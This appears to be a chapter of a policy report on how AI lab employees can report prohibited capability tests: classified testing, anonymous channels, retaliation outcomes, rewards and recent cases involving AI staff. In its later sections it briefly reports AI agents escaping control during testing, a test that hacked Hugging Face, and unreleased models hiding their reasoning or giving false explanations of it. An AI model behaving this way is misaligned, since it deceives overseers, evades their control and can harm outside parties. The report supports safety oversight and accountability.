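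She might still sue the lab under section 1102.5, because an inspector general is part of a government agency and she would have reported a violation of federal law. The federal government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national security grounds. If neither side can argue its case without that evidence, the judge may dismiss the lawsuit.

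Sibel Edmonds, a contract translator at the FBI, reported security problems and poor translations, and the FBI ended her contract in 2002. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2004 because of the state secrets privilege. Six months later, the Justice Department's inspector general published a summary concluding that her allegations had been at least a contributing factor in the FBI's decision. Under SB 53's burden of proof, a finding like that would have been enough to make the employer justify ending the contract.

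### Test B as a classified test

In Test B, a team copies a model without safeguards to an ordinary computing cluster and tests its biological-weapons capabilities there, although the company's framework allows this only on restricted servers. Suppose a defence agency had commissioned the test and classified the weights, the prompts and the answers.

The employee would then have a more serious violation to report. Federal rules forbid contractors from keeping classified material on a computer system the government has not approved for it, so the team would have broken those rules as well as the company's framework. The company would also have to report the breach to the government, and not reporting it would be another violation.

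Her evidence would be harder to use, though. In the original version of Test B, she could send California's attorney general the server's name and a page from the company's website. In this version, the server's name or even the fact that the test took place might be classified, and she could not assume that anyone in the attorney general's office was cleared to receive that information. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so if the contract had required the company to use that cluster, the company could argue that it had not violated SB 53.

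If the test is classified or export-controlled, a researcher should report it to the company's security officer or to the Defense Department's inspector general, whose hotline accepts classified complaints through secure systems. Her federal protection would depend on which agency commissioned the test.

| Who commissioned the test | Main federal protection | Can she sue under it? |
|---|---|---|
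| No one: the company ran it for itself | Usually none | No |
| A defence agency outside the intelligence community | The defence contractor law | Yes, after a complaint to the inspector general |
| The NSA or another intelligence agency | The intelligence whistleblower statutes | No |

An infrastructure engineer without a clearance might be the first to find the files. She should not open them or copy them as proof. She can report that files with classification markings are on the wrong cluster and let a cleared investigator examine them.

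### Is so much secrecy necessary?

There are good reasons to keep the channels narrow. If a whistleblower published the NSA's benchmark, hostile governments could learn which hacking abilities the United States fears most and how it tests for them. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. An employee who sees one part of a classified project may not realise which details are dangerous, and she cannot take them back once she publishes them.

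Many critics accept that some details should stay secret. The Cato Institute's Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, agrees that the government should withhold information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in the Daily Signal, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works."

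Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the Center for Democracy and Technology also signed, warns that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

Londoño's criteria are the hardest part to separate from the benchmark, since precise criteria could reveal much of it. But an employee can recognise most violations without them, as long as she knows who may use a model under review, where the company must keep it and whom to tell if something goes wrong. The government could publish those rules without revealing any test questions.

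Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the government's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority to set the standards for covered models and to decide which models meet them. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

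Outside assessors could find an error without an employee risking her career, but they might need protection themselves. They would be contractors' employees, and section 4712 would not cover what they learned while working for the NSA.

### A government project, and people cleared to receive reports

These problems would affect many more people if the government took over the development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the government could safely run a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of mental work. The paper doesn't argue for or against such a project.

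She proposes a formal channel for disagreements about safety, open to contractors as well as government employees. Her main model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for technical disputes, in which a three-person panel reviews an employee's objection. The panel should have relevant expertise and ideally come from outside the employee's chain of command. An employee could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case, and could appeal the decision. Unlike an ordinary hotline, this process would require the project to try to resolve the disagreement.

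For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system like CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also let any technical staff member halt a training run, but extending the pause would require approval from someone more senior. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage.

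Hastings-Woodhouse notes that existing law may not protect people who use an internal dissent channel. She wants Congress to consider covering these channels explicitly and protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Under the second change, someone who reported Test C would no longer have to show a "specific" danger. For contractors, however, Hastings-Woodhouse relies on the protections that became section 4712. If an intelligence agency ran the project, Congress would also have to remove that section's exclusions or amend the intelligence whistleblower statutes.

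A report also needs a recipient who can understand it. An inspector general's staff may have the right clearances but be unable to judge whether a model's score is alarming, while an AI specialist at another agency may not be allowed to see the score. LawAI's proposed office for confidential AI reports could employ people with both qualifications if Congress required some of its staff to hold clearances for nuclear and intelligence information. Its staff would also need authority to bring in other specialists quickly, because no small team could cover virology, hacking and nuclear weapons equally well.

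*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends helping AI companies obtain facility clearances, which allow a company to do classified work. It also suggests clearance-like systems for labs outside the government's classified programmes, to protect them against insiders who might steal or leak secrets. If more staff were cleared, an employee could lawfully discuss a classified test with more colleagues.

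A private clearance system could give managers a new way to retaliate. A lab could withdraw an employee's access after a report, call it a security decision and then dismiss her because she could no longer do her work. She could appeal to an inspector general only if the law or her contract provided one. If the government helps labs set up these systems, it could require an independent review whenever a company withdraws access from someone who has recently reported a problem.

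## Where can a report go, and can the reporter stay anonymous?

An employee who wants to report a prohibited test can go to her own company, a state attorney general, the EU AI Office, a member of Congress, a lawyer or a journalist. Several of them accept reports without a name. But few people usually know about a particular test, so her employer may work out who reported it even if the recipient never finds out. (Classified evidence can go only to people with the right clearance.)

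### Anonymity and confidentiality

A report is anonymous if nobody, including the recipient, knows who made it. It is confidential if the recipient knows the reporter's name but must not reveal it.

Investigators can work more easily with a confidential source than with an anonymous one, because they can interview her and check that she had access to the test. But the recipient of her report may be forced to reveal her name, which can't happen if the recipient never had it. For example, the European Central Bank's *BRM privacy statement* says the bank needs an informant's explicit consent to reveal their identity, unless a court order requires it.

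An encrypted two-way mailbox lets investigators reply to an anonymous reporter, which they can't do with an ordinary anonymous letter. The employee sends her report through a website, which gives her login details for that case. She logs in later to read the investigators' questions and answer them, and she never gives a name or an email address. She can still reveal her identity by using a company laptop, or by uploading a document whose hidden data includes the name of the person who saved it.

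A lawyer can also pass messages between the reporter and the agency. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but an anonymous reporter must use a lawyer to qualify for a reward. The lawyer checks the reporter's identity, keeps her signed form and submits the tip without her name. The SEC sends its questions to the lawyer and doesn't learn who the reporter is until it is ready to pay her.

The SEC can act only if the company may have broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its testing. But a lawyer can write to other agencies on a researcher's behalf in much the same way. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets covers indirect disclosures to officials, so she doesn't lose it by using a lawyer. She needs a lawyer of her own, because the company's lawyers represent the company.

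### The channels compared

The table covers a Californian employee who reports Test B, in which a team runs an unreleased model on servers that the company's framework prohibits.

| Channel | Who reads the report | Anonymous two-way contact | What the recipient can do | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel or board | Whoever the company chooses | Usually possible at large developers | Stop the test at once | Yes |
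| California attorney general | State lawyers, then any agency they refer it to | Not guaranteed | Subpoena records and sue | Yes |
| New York attorney general | State lawyers | Anonymous reports accepted; ask about replies | Subpoena records; sue if New York law applies | Probably |
| EU AI Office | Three designated staff | Yes | Demand documents, test the model and fine the company | Doubtful |
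| Member of Congress | The member's staff | Depends on the office | Ask questions, hold hearings and create publicity | Uncertain |
| Her own lawyer | The lawyer | The lawyer knows her name but can hide it from others | Advise her and report for her | The conversation is privileged |
| Support group | Its staff or chosen experts | Sometimes | Find a lawyer, money or expert advice | Usually none |
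| Journalist | The journalist and editors | Often | Publish | Usually none |

### Inside the company

A manager can stop a test the same day it is reported, but a regulator is unlikely to act that fast. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel. Developers must also send the reporter monthly updates, which implies that the channel lets them reply.

LawAI thinks companies will probably be able to identify people who use the anonymous channel, especially if only covered employees can use it, because that leaves fewer suspects. The Act does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. It also does not specify who runs the channel, so the legal department or even an executive who approved the test could run it.

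Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the reporting channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and that employees be able to write to the board directly. Before sending a report, an employee can ask who will read it, preferably as part of a general question about the policy.

Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the risks of self-policing. An internal report can also alert the people responsible for the test while they still control the evidence. If an employee reports internally and later goes to a regulator, her earlier complaint makes her an obvious suspect.

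### California's attorney general

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline for possible violations of state or federal law. The staff refer each call to the appropriate authority, which may then investigate. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the attorney general's office and that authority to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review.

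LawAI writes that California's outside channels have no confidentiality requirements. The hotline rule is a narrow exception that covers only the hotline's initial review. SB 53 also lets the attorney general forward covered employees' reports. CalMatters (2025) reported that the governor and state legislators would receive the incident reports sent to the state's emergency services office, possibly with some information removed. Each additional reader might notice a detail that identifies the author.

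The annual public report on these disclosures carries less risk because the attorney general must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown he is willing to act on a capability test. In August 2026 he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

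The lawsuit also shows why he might need an insider. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

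In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has decided who is right. Either way, if an employee could name one missing incident and say where the company kept its logs, the state could ask for those specific records.

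Boone also reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's practices a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make the company change them and give up any profits from them. If a court accepts this argument, the attorney general could act on a danger to the public even if the company had followed every AI law. That could help with Test C, in which a model does the research to build its successor without breaking any specific rule. But the OpenAI case involves an actual break-in, and a court might be less willing to call a test a nuisance if the test had harmed nobody.

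### New York's appeal to AI workers

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's secure whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous reports. She addressed the appeal to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a company, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

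James's office says its civil powers can extend to violations of the federal anti-hacking law, so she could act on Test A, an attack on a logistics company's live network, if it affected New York. From January 2027 she can also sue companies that break the RAISE Act, and Test B could be a violation. Until then she can enforce the state's data-security law, but that law protects people's private information, not a model like the one Test B exposes.

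Before sending a report, an employee should check whether the portal lets investigators write back. If it doesn't, she has to put everything they need into one message or report through a lawyer.

New York's whistleblower law makes anonymity harder, because it usually requires an employee to try to notify her employer first. If she raises Test B with her supervisor on Monday and the attorney general asks about it on Friday, the supervisor will soon work out who reported it. She could notify the company anonymously, but she might later have to prove that the note was hers. She should ask a lawyer whether one of the law's exceptions applies before she uses the portal.

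### The EU AI Office's mailbox

The EU AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises, including contractors and shareholders. They can send documents, follow the progress of their report and answer questions without giving their names.

Three designated staff receive the reports, and the office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the reporter within 14 whether the case falls within its powers, according to eucrim. It then has three to six months, the same as a national authority, to report back on what it has done.

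AIWI praises the design but says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. It also advised the office on the tool's policies, so it is not neutral.

The AI Office runs a second form for general complaints about AI companies. Complainants must give their identity and contact details on this form, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. An employee who used it by mistake would reveal her name when she filed.

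The tool accepts more kinds of report than EU law protects. Besides violations of the AI Act, the office invites information about "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee could therefore use it to describe Test C. The office might ask the company how it manages the risk of losing control of its model, but the employee would have little legal protection if the company identified her.

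Californians can use it too, but EU law does not protect them from retaliation, so they have to rely mainly on anonymity. They also need to leave trade secrets and export-controlled information out of their reports.

### Congress and the press

Members of Congress can question a company publicly, and committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, but neither can fine a lab or order it to stop a test. An employee who writes to a member's office should ask who will see her message and whether the office will contact the company about it.

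SB 53 may not cover a report to a member of Congress, but California's general statute might. It protects people who give information to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). An employee who answers questions from a committee already investigating her company therefore has a better claim to protection than one who writes to a member about something new.

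Journalists can only publicise a test, but publicity sometimes works faster than a regulator. OpenAI dropped its lifelong non-disparagement terms within days of a news story. Many news organisations run encrypted mailboxes, and California's shield law allows journalists to refuse to name their sources. None of this protects the source's job if the company identifies her another way.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. A company would have trouble tracing such a widely shared worry to one person, but a regulator could not do much with it unless someone added the name of a model or the date of a test.

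### Lawyers and support groups

Kodama and Chen advise employees to consult a lawyer before reporting, even through an internal channel. Many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations. AIWI keeps a list of lawyers who take AI cases and will put people in touch with one anonymously. The US House of Representatives also publishes a list of organisations that support whistleblowers.

AIWI also offers grants towards legal defence and runs a service called Third Opinion, which lets an employee anonymously question independent experts she helps choose. The service is for questions that reveal no confidential information. For Test C, she might ask what safeguards a company should have before it lets a model design its successor. The answer could help her decide whether the danger is real, and later help show that her belief was reasonable.

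An expert or support group is not a government official, so the trade-secret immunity does not cover what a researcher tells them unless they are acting as her lawyers. If she describes the actual test, she may have leaked it. She should keep her question general and save the details for her lawyer.

### How an employer narrows the list

All these channels can keep a name secret, but none of them controls what the employer already knows. Suppose 12 people know about Test B, and one of them reports it anonymously. If the company has no other evidence, then from its point of view each of them has a 1 in 12 chance of being the reporter.

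The attorney general then names one server and asks for its logs. Only three of the 12 knew which server the team had used, so the chance that any one of those three is the reporter rises to 1 in 3. One of them had complained about the test to her manager. Suppose the company thinks this makes her five times as likely to have reported it as either of the other two. The chance that she is the reporter is then 5 / (5 + 1 + 1), or 5 in 7.

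Finally, the company checks its access logs. One of the other two never opened the server's records, and the company rules him out.

| What the company learns | People left | Chance that it was the one who complained |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reported the test | 12 | 1 in 12 (8%) |
| The report named the server | 3 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| She had complained internally | 3 | 5 in 7 (71%) |
| One colleague never opened the records | 2 | 5 in 6 (83%) |

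The factor of five is invented, but the result does not depend on it much. If the company thought the complaint made her only twice as likely to report, the chance that she was the reporter would be 50 percent before it checked the logs. With a factor of ten, it would be 83 percent. If the logs also showed that she had reread the company's framework and searched for the server's name the night before the report arrived, the company would have little doubt that she was the reporter, whichever factor it used.

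In this example, the company inferred her name from the attorney general's request and its own records, without anyone leaking it. A probability of 5 in 7 leaves a 29 percent chance that one of the other two sent the report. In that case, a company that acted on its suspicion would punish someone who had only complained to her manager. California's general statute would still protect her as a suspected reporter.

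In real cases, the reporter can be harder or easier to identify than in this example. If the 12 had mentioned the test to colleagues over lunch, the company might have 40 suspects. If only two people had ever had access to the model, anonymity would give the reporter almost no protection from the start.

### Enough detail to act on

She could have left out the name of the server. But an investigator who reads only that a lab "runs dangerous tests on insecure machines" cannot tell whether the anonymous sender works there or has read about it online. The most useful facts about Test B are the server, the date and the model version, which are also the facts that the fewest people know.

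With a two-way mailbox or a lawyer, she does not have to settle this at the start. She can begin with what all 12 people know, explain which records would confirm it, and wait for questions. If the investigators need the server's name, she can ask how they plan to use it before giving it to them.

Investigators can help protect a reporter's anonymity by requesting more records than they need. A subpoena for six months of logs from every computing cluster would include the relevant server without singling it out. The company would need more time to comply and the state would have far more to read, and OpenAI's dispute with California suggests that a company may resist a broad request. A regulator could hide its source more simply if it routinely interviewed a lab's whole staff.

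Opening files she doesn't need for her job would add a record with her name on it to the logs, so she is safer writing down what she already knows. Waiting a few weeks would make the timing less revealing, but the company might delete the evidence or keep running the test in the meantime. A lawyer can rewrite the report so that colleagues don't recognise her style.

Whether a reporter can stay anonymous also depends on the kind of test. The logistics company attacked in Test A has its own records of the intrusion, so an investigation could plausibly have begun there, and the lab could not be sure that anyone inside had talked. Tests B and C leave no trace outside the lab, and very few people may have seen the full results of Test C.

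### Proving that the company knew

Anonymity can make retaliation less likely but harder to prove. Suppose a researcher reports a test anonymously, and two months later the company dismisses her, citing missed deadlines. If she sues, the company can say it didn't know who reported the test, and she has no email to her manager to show otherwise.

Retaliation is hard to prove even for people who object openly. An OpenAI safety executive lost her job after opposing a product launch, and Sayidali and colleagues write that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". Her employer could not deny knowing about her objections, whereas an anonymous reporter also has to prove that the employer knew who made the report.

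California law makes this somewhat easier. Because the general statute covers suspected reporters, she needs to show only that the company suspected her of reporting. SB 497, a 2023 state law that Ganz and Koch recommend as a model, also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. But the company can rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the managers who dismissed her didn't suspect her.

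Her best evidence may come from the company's search for her. In a lawsuit, her lawyer can demand messages in which managers discussed who had talked, and records of anyone who examined her account after the attorney general's first letter. If the company used its access logs to find her, there may be a record of that too.

She also has to prove that she made the report. A lawyer who submitted it for her can keep a dated copy as proof, and the login details for a mailbox may also work. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive explicitly protects anonymous reporters whose employers later identify them, and it puts most of the burden of proof on the company.

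She can also choose to give up her anonymity. Her lawyer can tell the company in writing that she made a protected report, which makes it very hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know. If she does this too early, she loses any protection she had from the company's doubt about who reported. Sending the letter makes more sense once her managers have started to treat her as the culprit, because by then she has little anonymity left to lose and a dated letter could decide her case.

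## How well do whistleblower protections work?

Most people who complain to the US Labor Department about retaliation get nothing. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who report fraud on shareholders, about one complaint in five has recently ended in a settlement or a ruling for the employee. No comparable figures exist for AI, and no publicly known case involves an employee who reported a prohibited capability test, so the evidence on what a researcher can expect comes mainly from other industries.

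### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) investigated what would persuade people to report to a government office for AI whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They researched each case for 90 to 180 minutes, mainly in interviews and news reports, and recorded 58 facts about it.

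At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation, and three others may have, which gives a range of 57 to 67 percent. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent and helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent, including Erin Brockovich, who earned $2.5 million from a pollution case.

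Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside it. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone outside. Only four (13 percent) sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, often alongside others. At least a third also had a grudge, and 27 percent had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when they were unsure.

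### What a sample of famous cases can show

The study included only people whose reports succeeded. It cannot show that legal protection or money makes anyone more likely to report, because it has no one to compare them with who kept silent or whose report failed. It probably also understates the effect of fear. At least 43 percent of these whistleblowers feared retaliation but reported anyway, and the study leaves out the people who stayed silent out of fear.

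Fame also distorts the figures. Whistleblowers who stay anonymous rarely become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably well above 13 percent. The retaliation figure may be too high, because retaliation makes a case more newsworthy. Even with a random sample of 30, the retaliation figure would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

Some of the findings match research that does not rely on famous cases. A study of British whistleblowers also found that they turn to more independent recipients over time. Another study, of 26 people who had reported pharmaceutical companies, found that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although all stood to gain a share of any money recovered. Half had stress-related health problems.

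If AI researchers behave similarly, many will tell a manager before they tell a regulator. If the lab handles that report well, they may never go to the regulator.

### What happens to retaliation claims

Most of the early Sarbanes-Oxley complaints failed. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's study of every decision from the law's first three years, found that the Labor Department's investigators resolved 361 complaints and ruled for the employee in 13 of them, or 3.6 percent. On appeal, the department's judges ruled for the employee in six of 93 cases.

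Most of these employees lost before anyone decided whether the company had retaliated. Investigators rejected two-thirds of cases for not meeting the law's formal requirements, for example because the employer was a private subsidiary or the report did not concern a kind of fraud the law covers. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint. Judges considered the reason for the dismissal in only a few cases, and employees won 56 percent of those.

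Congress has since extended that deadline to 180 days and brought private subsidiaries under the law, but results have improved less than one might expect. The table uses figures for 2018 to 2023 from OSHA, the workplace-safety agency that investigates these complaints for the Labor Department. It includes the airline whistleblower law because the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) uses the same procedures.

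| Outcome | Sarbanes-Oxley | Airline law |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling for the employee | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) |
| Settlement | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) |
| Complaint dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) |
| Employee withdrew | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) |
| Employee took the case to federal court | 89 (11%) | 0 |
| Total | 803 | 484 |

A 1 percent success rate understates how well the law works, because companies have good reason to settle the strongest claims. Settlements can also be large. In March 2025, a former executive of two subsidiaries of the energy company SunEdison settled a Sarbanes-Oxley claim for $34.5 million, according to the law firm Proskauer. But few researchers could afford to litigate for years, as he did.

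These figures are also a poor measure of deterrence. If a company's lawyers talk a manager out of firing a whistleblower, the law has worked, but no complaint appears in the statistics. The figures also don't show how many of the dismissed complaints deserved to succeed.

An early reinstatement order from the Labor Department may not get an employee her job back. In October 2024, a federal appeals court declined to enforce such an order for two employees, Proskauer reports.

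Federal employees have stronger legal protection, but their cases can be slow too. In 2021 a technologist at the Department of Veterans Affairs analysed 716,000 benefit claims and found that an AI tool meant to speed them up was delaying them by five days on average. The department withdrew the tool that July and removed him the same week, although it had rated his work "Fully Successful". A federal board dismissed his appeal. A court revived it on September 22, 2026, more than five years after his removal (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*). The ruling gave him only the right to have the board hear his case.

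### Do rewards work?

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects through a case they helped bring. According to GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the case must lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. Beri and Baker note that the SEC programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total does not show how much of the misconduct the SEC would have discovered without the whistleblowers.

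Economists have tried to measure the effect of rewards by comparing situations with and without them. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees had exposed 41 percent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Rewards under the False Claims Act are often available in health care because the government is a major customer. But health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

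Berger and Lee (2022) studied deterrence by comparing companies whose employees first became eligible for rewards through the SEC programme with companies already exposed to similar state laws. Accounting fraud became less likely in the first group relative to the second. Neither study covers safety violations, which rarely produce recovered money to fund rewards.

Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, also found that rewards make people more likely to report. The evidence conflicts on whether money weakens people's moral motives for reporting. The 30 case studies cannot resolve this question because only four of those whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them.

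Whether an AI researcher can get a reward for reporting depends on which agency enforces the law. The IRS and the SEC pay rewards. The Federal Trade Commission could act if a lab deceived its customers about safety, but according to GAO it cannot pay rewards or protect a whistleblower from retaliation. The Justice Department's antitrust division paid its first reward, $1 million to an anonymous whistleblower, in January 2026. Neither California's SB 53 nor the AWPA offers rewards.

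### Could a share of a fine replace lost equity?

SB 53 allows a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. If California adopted the SEC's percentages and imposed that fine for Test B, the lab's breach of its own framework, the employee who reported it would receive between $100,000 and $300,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. The largest possible reward would replace about 15 percent of that:

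- 30% of $1 million = $300,000
- $300,000 / $2 million = 15%

To pay the employee $2 million, the state would have to fine the company $6.7 million at the 30 percent rate, or $20 million at the 10 percent rate. These figures assume she is certain the state will fine the company. If she thinks the chance is only one in four, the fine would have to be about $27 million at the 30 percent rate for her expected reward to reach $2 million.

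If California also copied the SEC's threshold, a researcher whose report led to a fine of exactly $1 million would get no award, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million.

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 30 percent of the fine, since they may give up unusually lucrative careers. But they argue that the reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise an employee and her employer could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit. A reward from a single $1 million fine therefore cannot replace $2 million in lost equity.

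Larger fines would help more than giving whistleblowers a larger percentage of them. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum fine of 1 percent of revenue for retaliation. If a company with revenue of $5 billion had to pay 1 percent for the test itself, the fine would be $50 million, and a whistleblower's 10 percent share would be $5 million.

The comparison with Kokotajlo is somewhat pessimistic, because not every whistleblower loses that much. OpenAI has promised not to cancel equity that former employees have already earned, and a researcher who wins a retaliation case can recover lost pay. A reward could still matter to someone who expects to lose such a case, or who has already left the industry. Someone who reports Test C would get no reward, because the test breaks no rule and so leads to no fine.

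### What has happened to AI staff

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive OpenAI fired in January 2026, had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and the public evidence does not show which account is right.

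Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued it in a California court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he says that his supervisor rejected his proposals for safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to company leaders. xAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

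Kim's lawsuit could show how well California's older laws protect AI staff. SB 53 took effect after his dismissal, so he probably cannot rely on it. He says he warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". xAI may argue that he was predicting violations, while section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects people who report them.

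Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company told CBS News that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Tech Times UK reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

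Both accounts could be partly true. A company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics, and under California law a protected report need only have contributed to a dismissal. But whistleblower law does not normally cover reports to a safety organisation, so it may not help the researchers if the dispute is only about what they gave to one. In an open letter, they warned that the firings could have a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

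Other researchers have resigned and then spoken publicly. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote on X that neither of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, was "acting responsibly". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also did not think private companies should make such decisions alone.

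Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Hubinger still worked there, so at least some staff can criticise their employer openly. But they can do so only as long as the company tolerates it, because a post on X is not a protected disclosure.

More than two dozen sources told Axios in November 2026 that some unreleased models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave false explanations for it. Some sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve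 security.

| Who spoke | Where they raised their concerns | Was the channel protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim, xAI | Inside the company | Yes, if he had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the law |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Inside the company, as far as is known | Yes, on the same condition |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | On X | No |
| Three OpenAI researchers | Reportedly with an outside safety group | Probably not |
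| Axios's sources | To a journalist | No |

Nobody in the table is publicly known to have reported to a government agency, and none of them has publicly accused a lab of running a prohibited capability evaluation. The concerns that Axios reported come closest, because they involve internal tests, but they resemble Test C more than Test A or B. The best-known test that may have broken the law is OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026, which became public because its victim, Hugging Face, announced the break-in.

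Successful confidential reports would not appear in a list like this one. For example, an employee may already have told California's attorney general about a test without her employer or the press finding out. These cases therefore cannot show how often AI staff use protected channels or how well those channels work.

### Mistaken and self-interested reports

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, employ enough staff to assess reports, advise people before they report and help foreign whistleblowers get visas. An office that attracts more reports will also receive more unfounded ones. An innocent company would have to spend time answering investigators, and the whistleblower's colleagues could fall under suspicion. Labs might also respond by running fewer dangerous-capability tests or letting fewer people see the results, which would reduce safety.

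Beri and Baker argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed. A company has less reason to obey the law if it expects fines either way, but it still has good reason to obey if investigators reject nearly all false reports. This argument is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the costs of an investigation that ends without a fine.

Staffing is also very important. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that only 30 to 50 employees sort these tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each per year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but its staff would need to understand virology or computer security to recognise a serious one.

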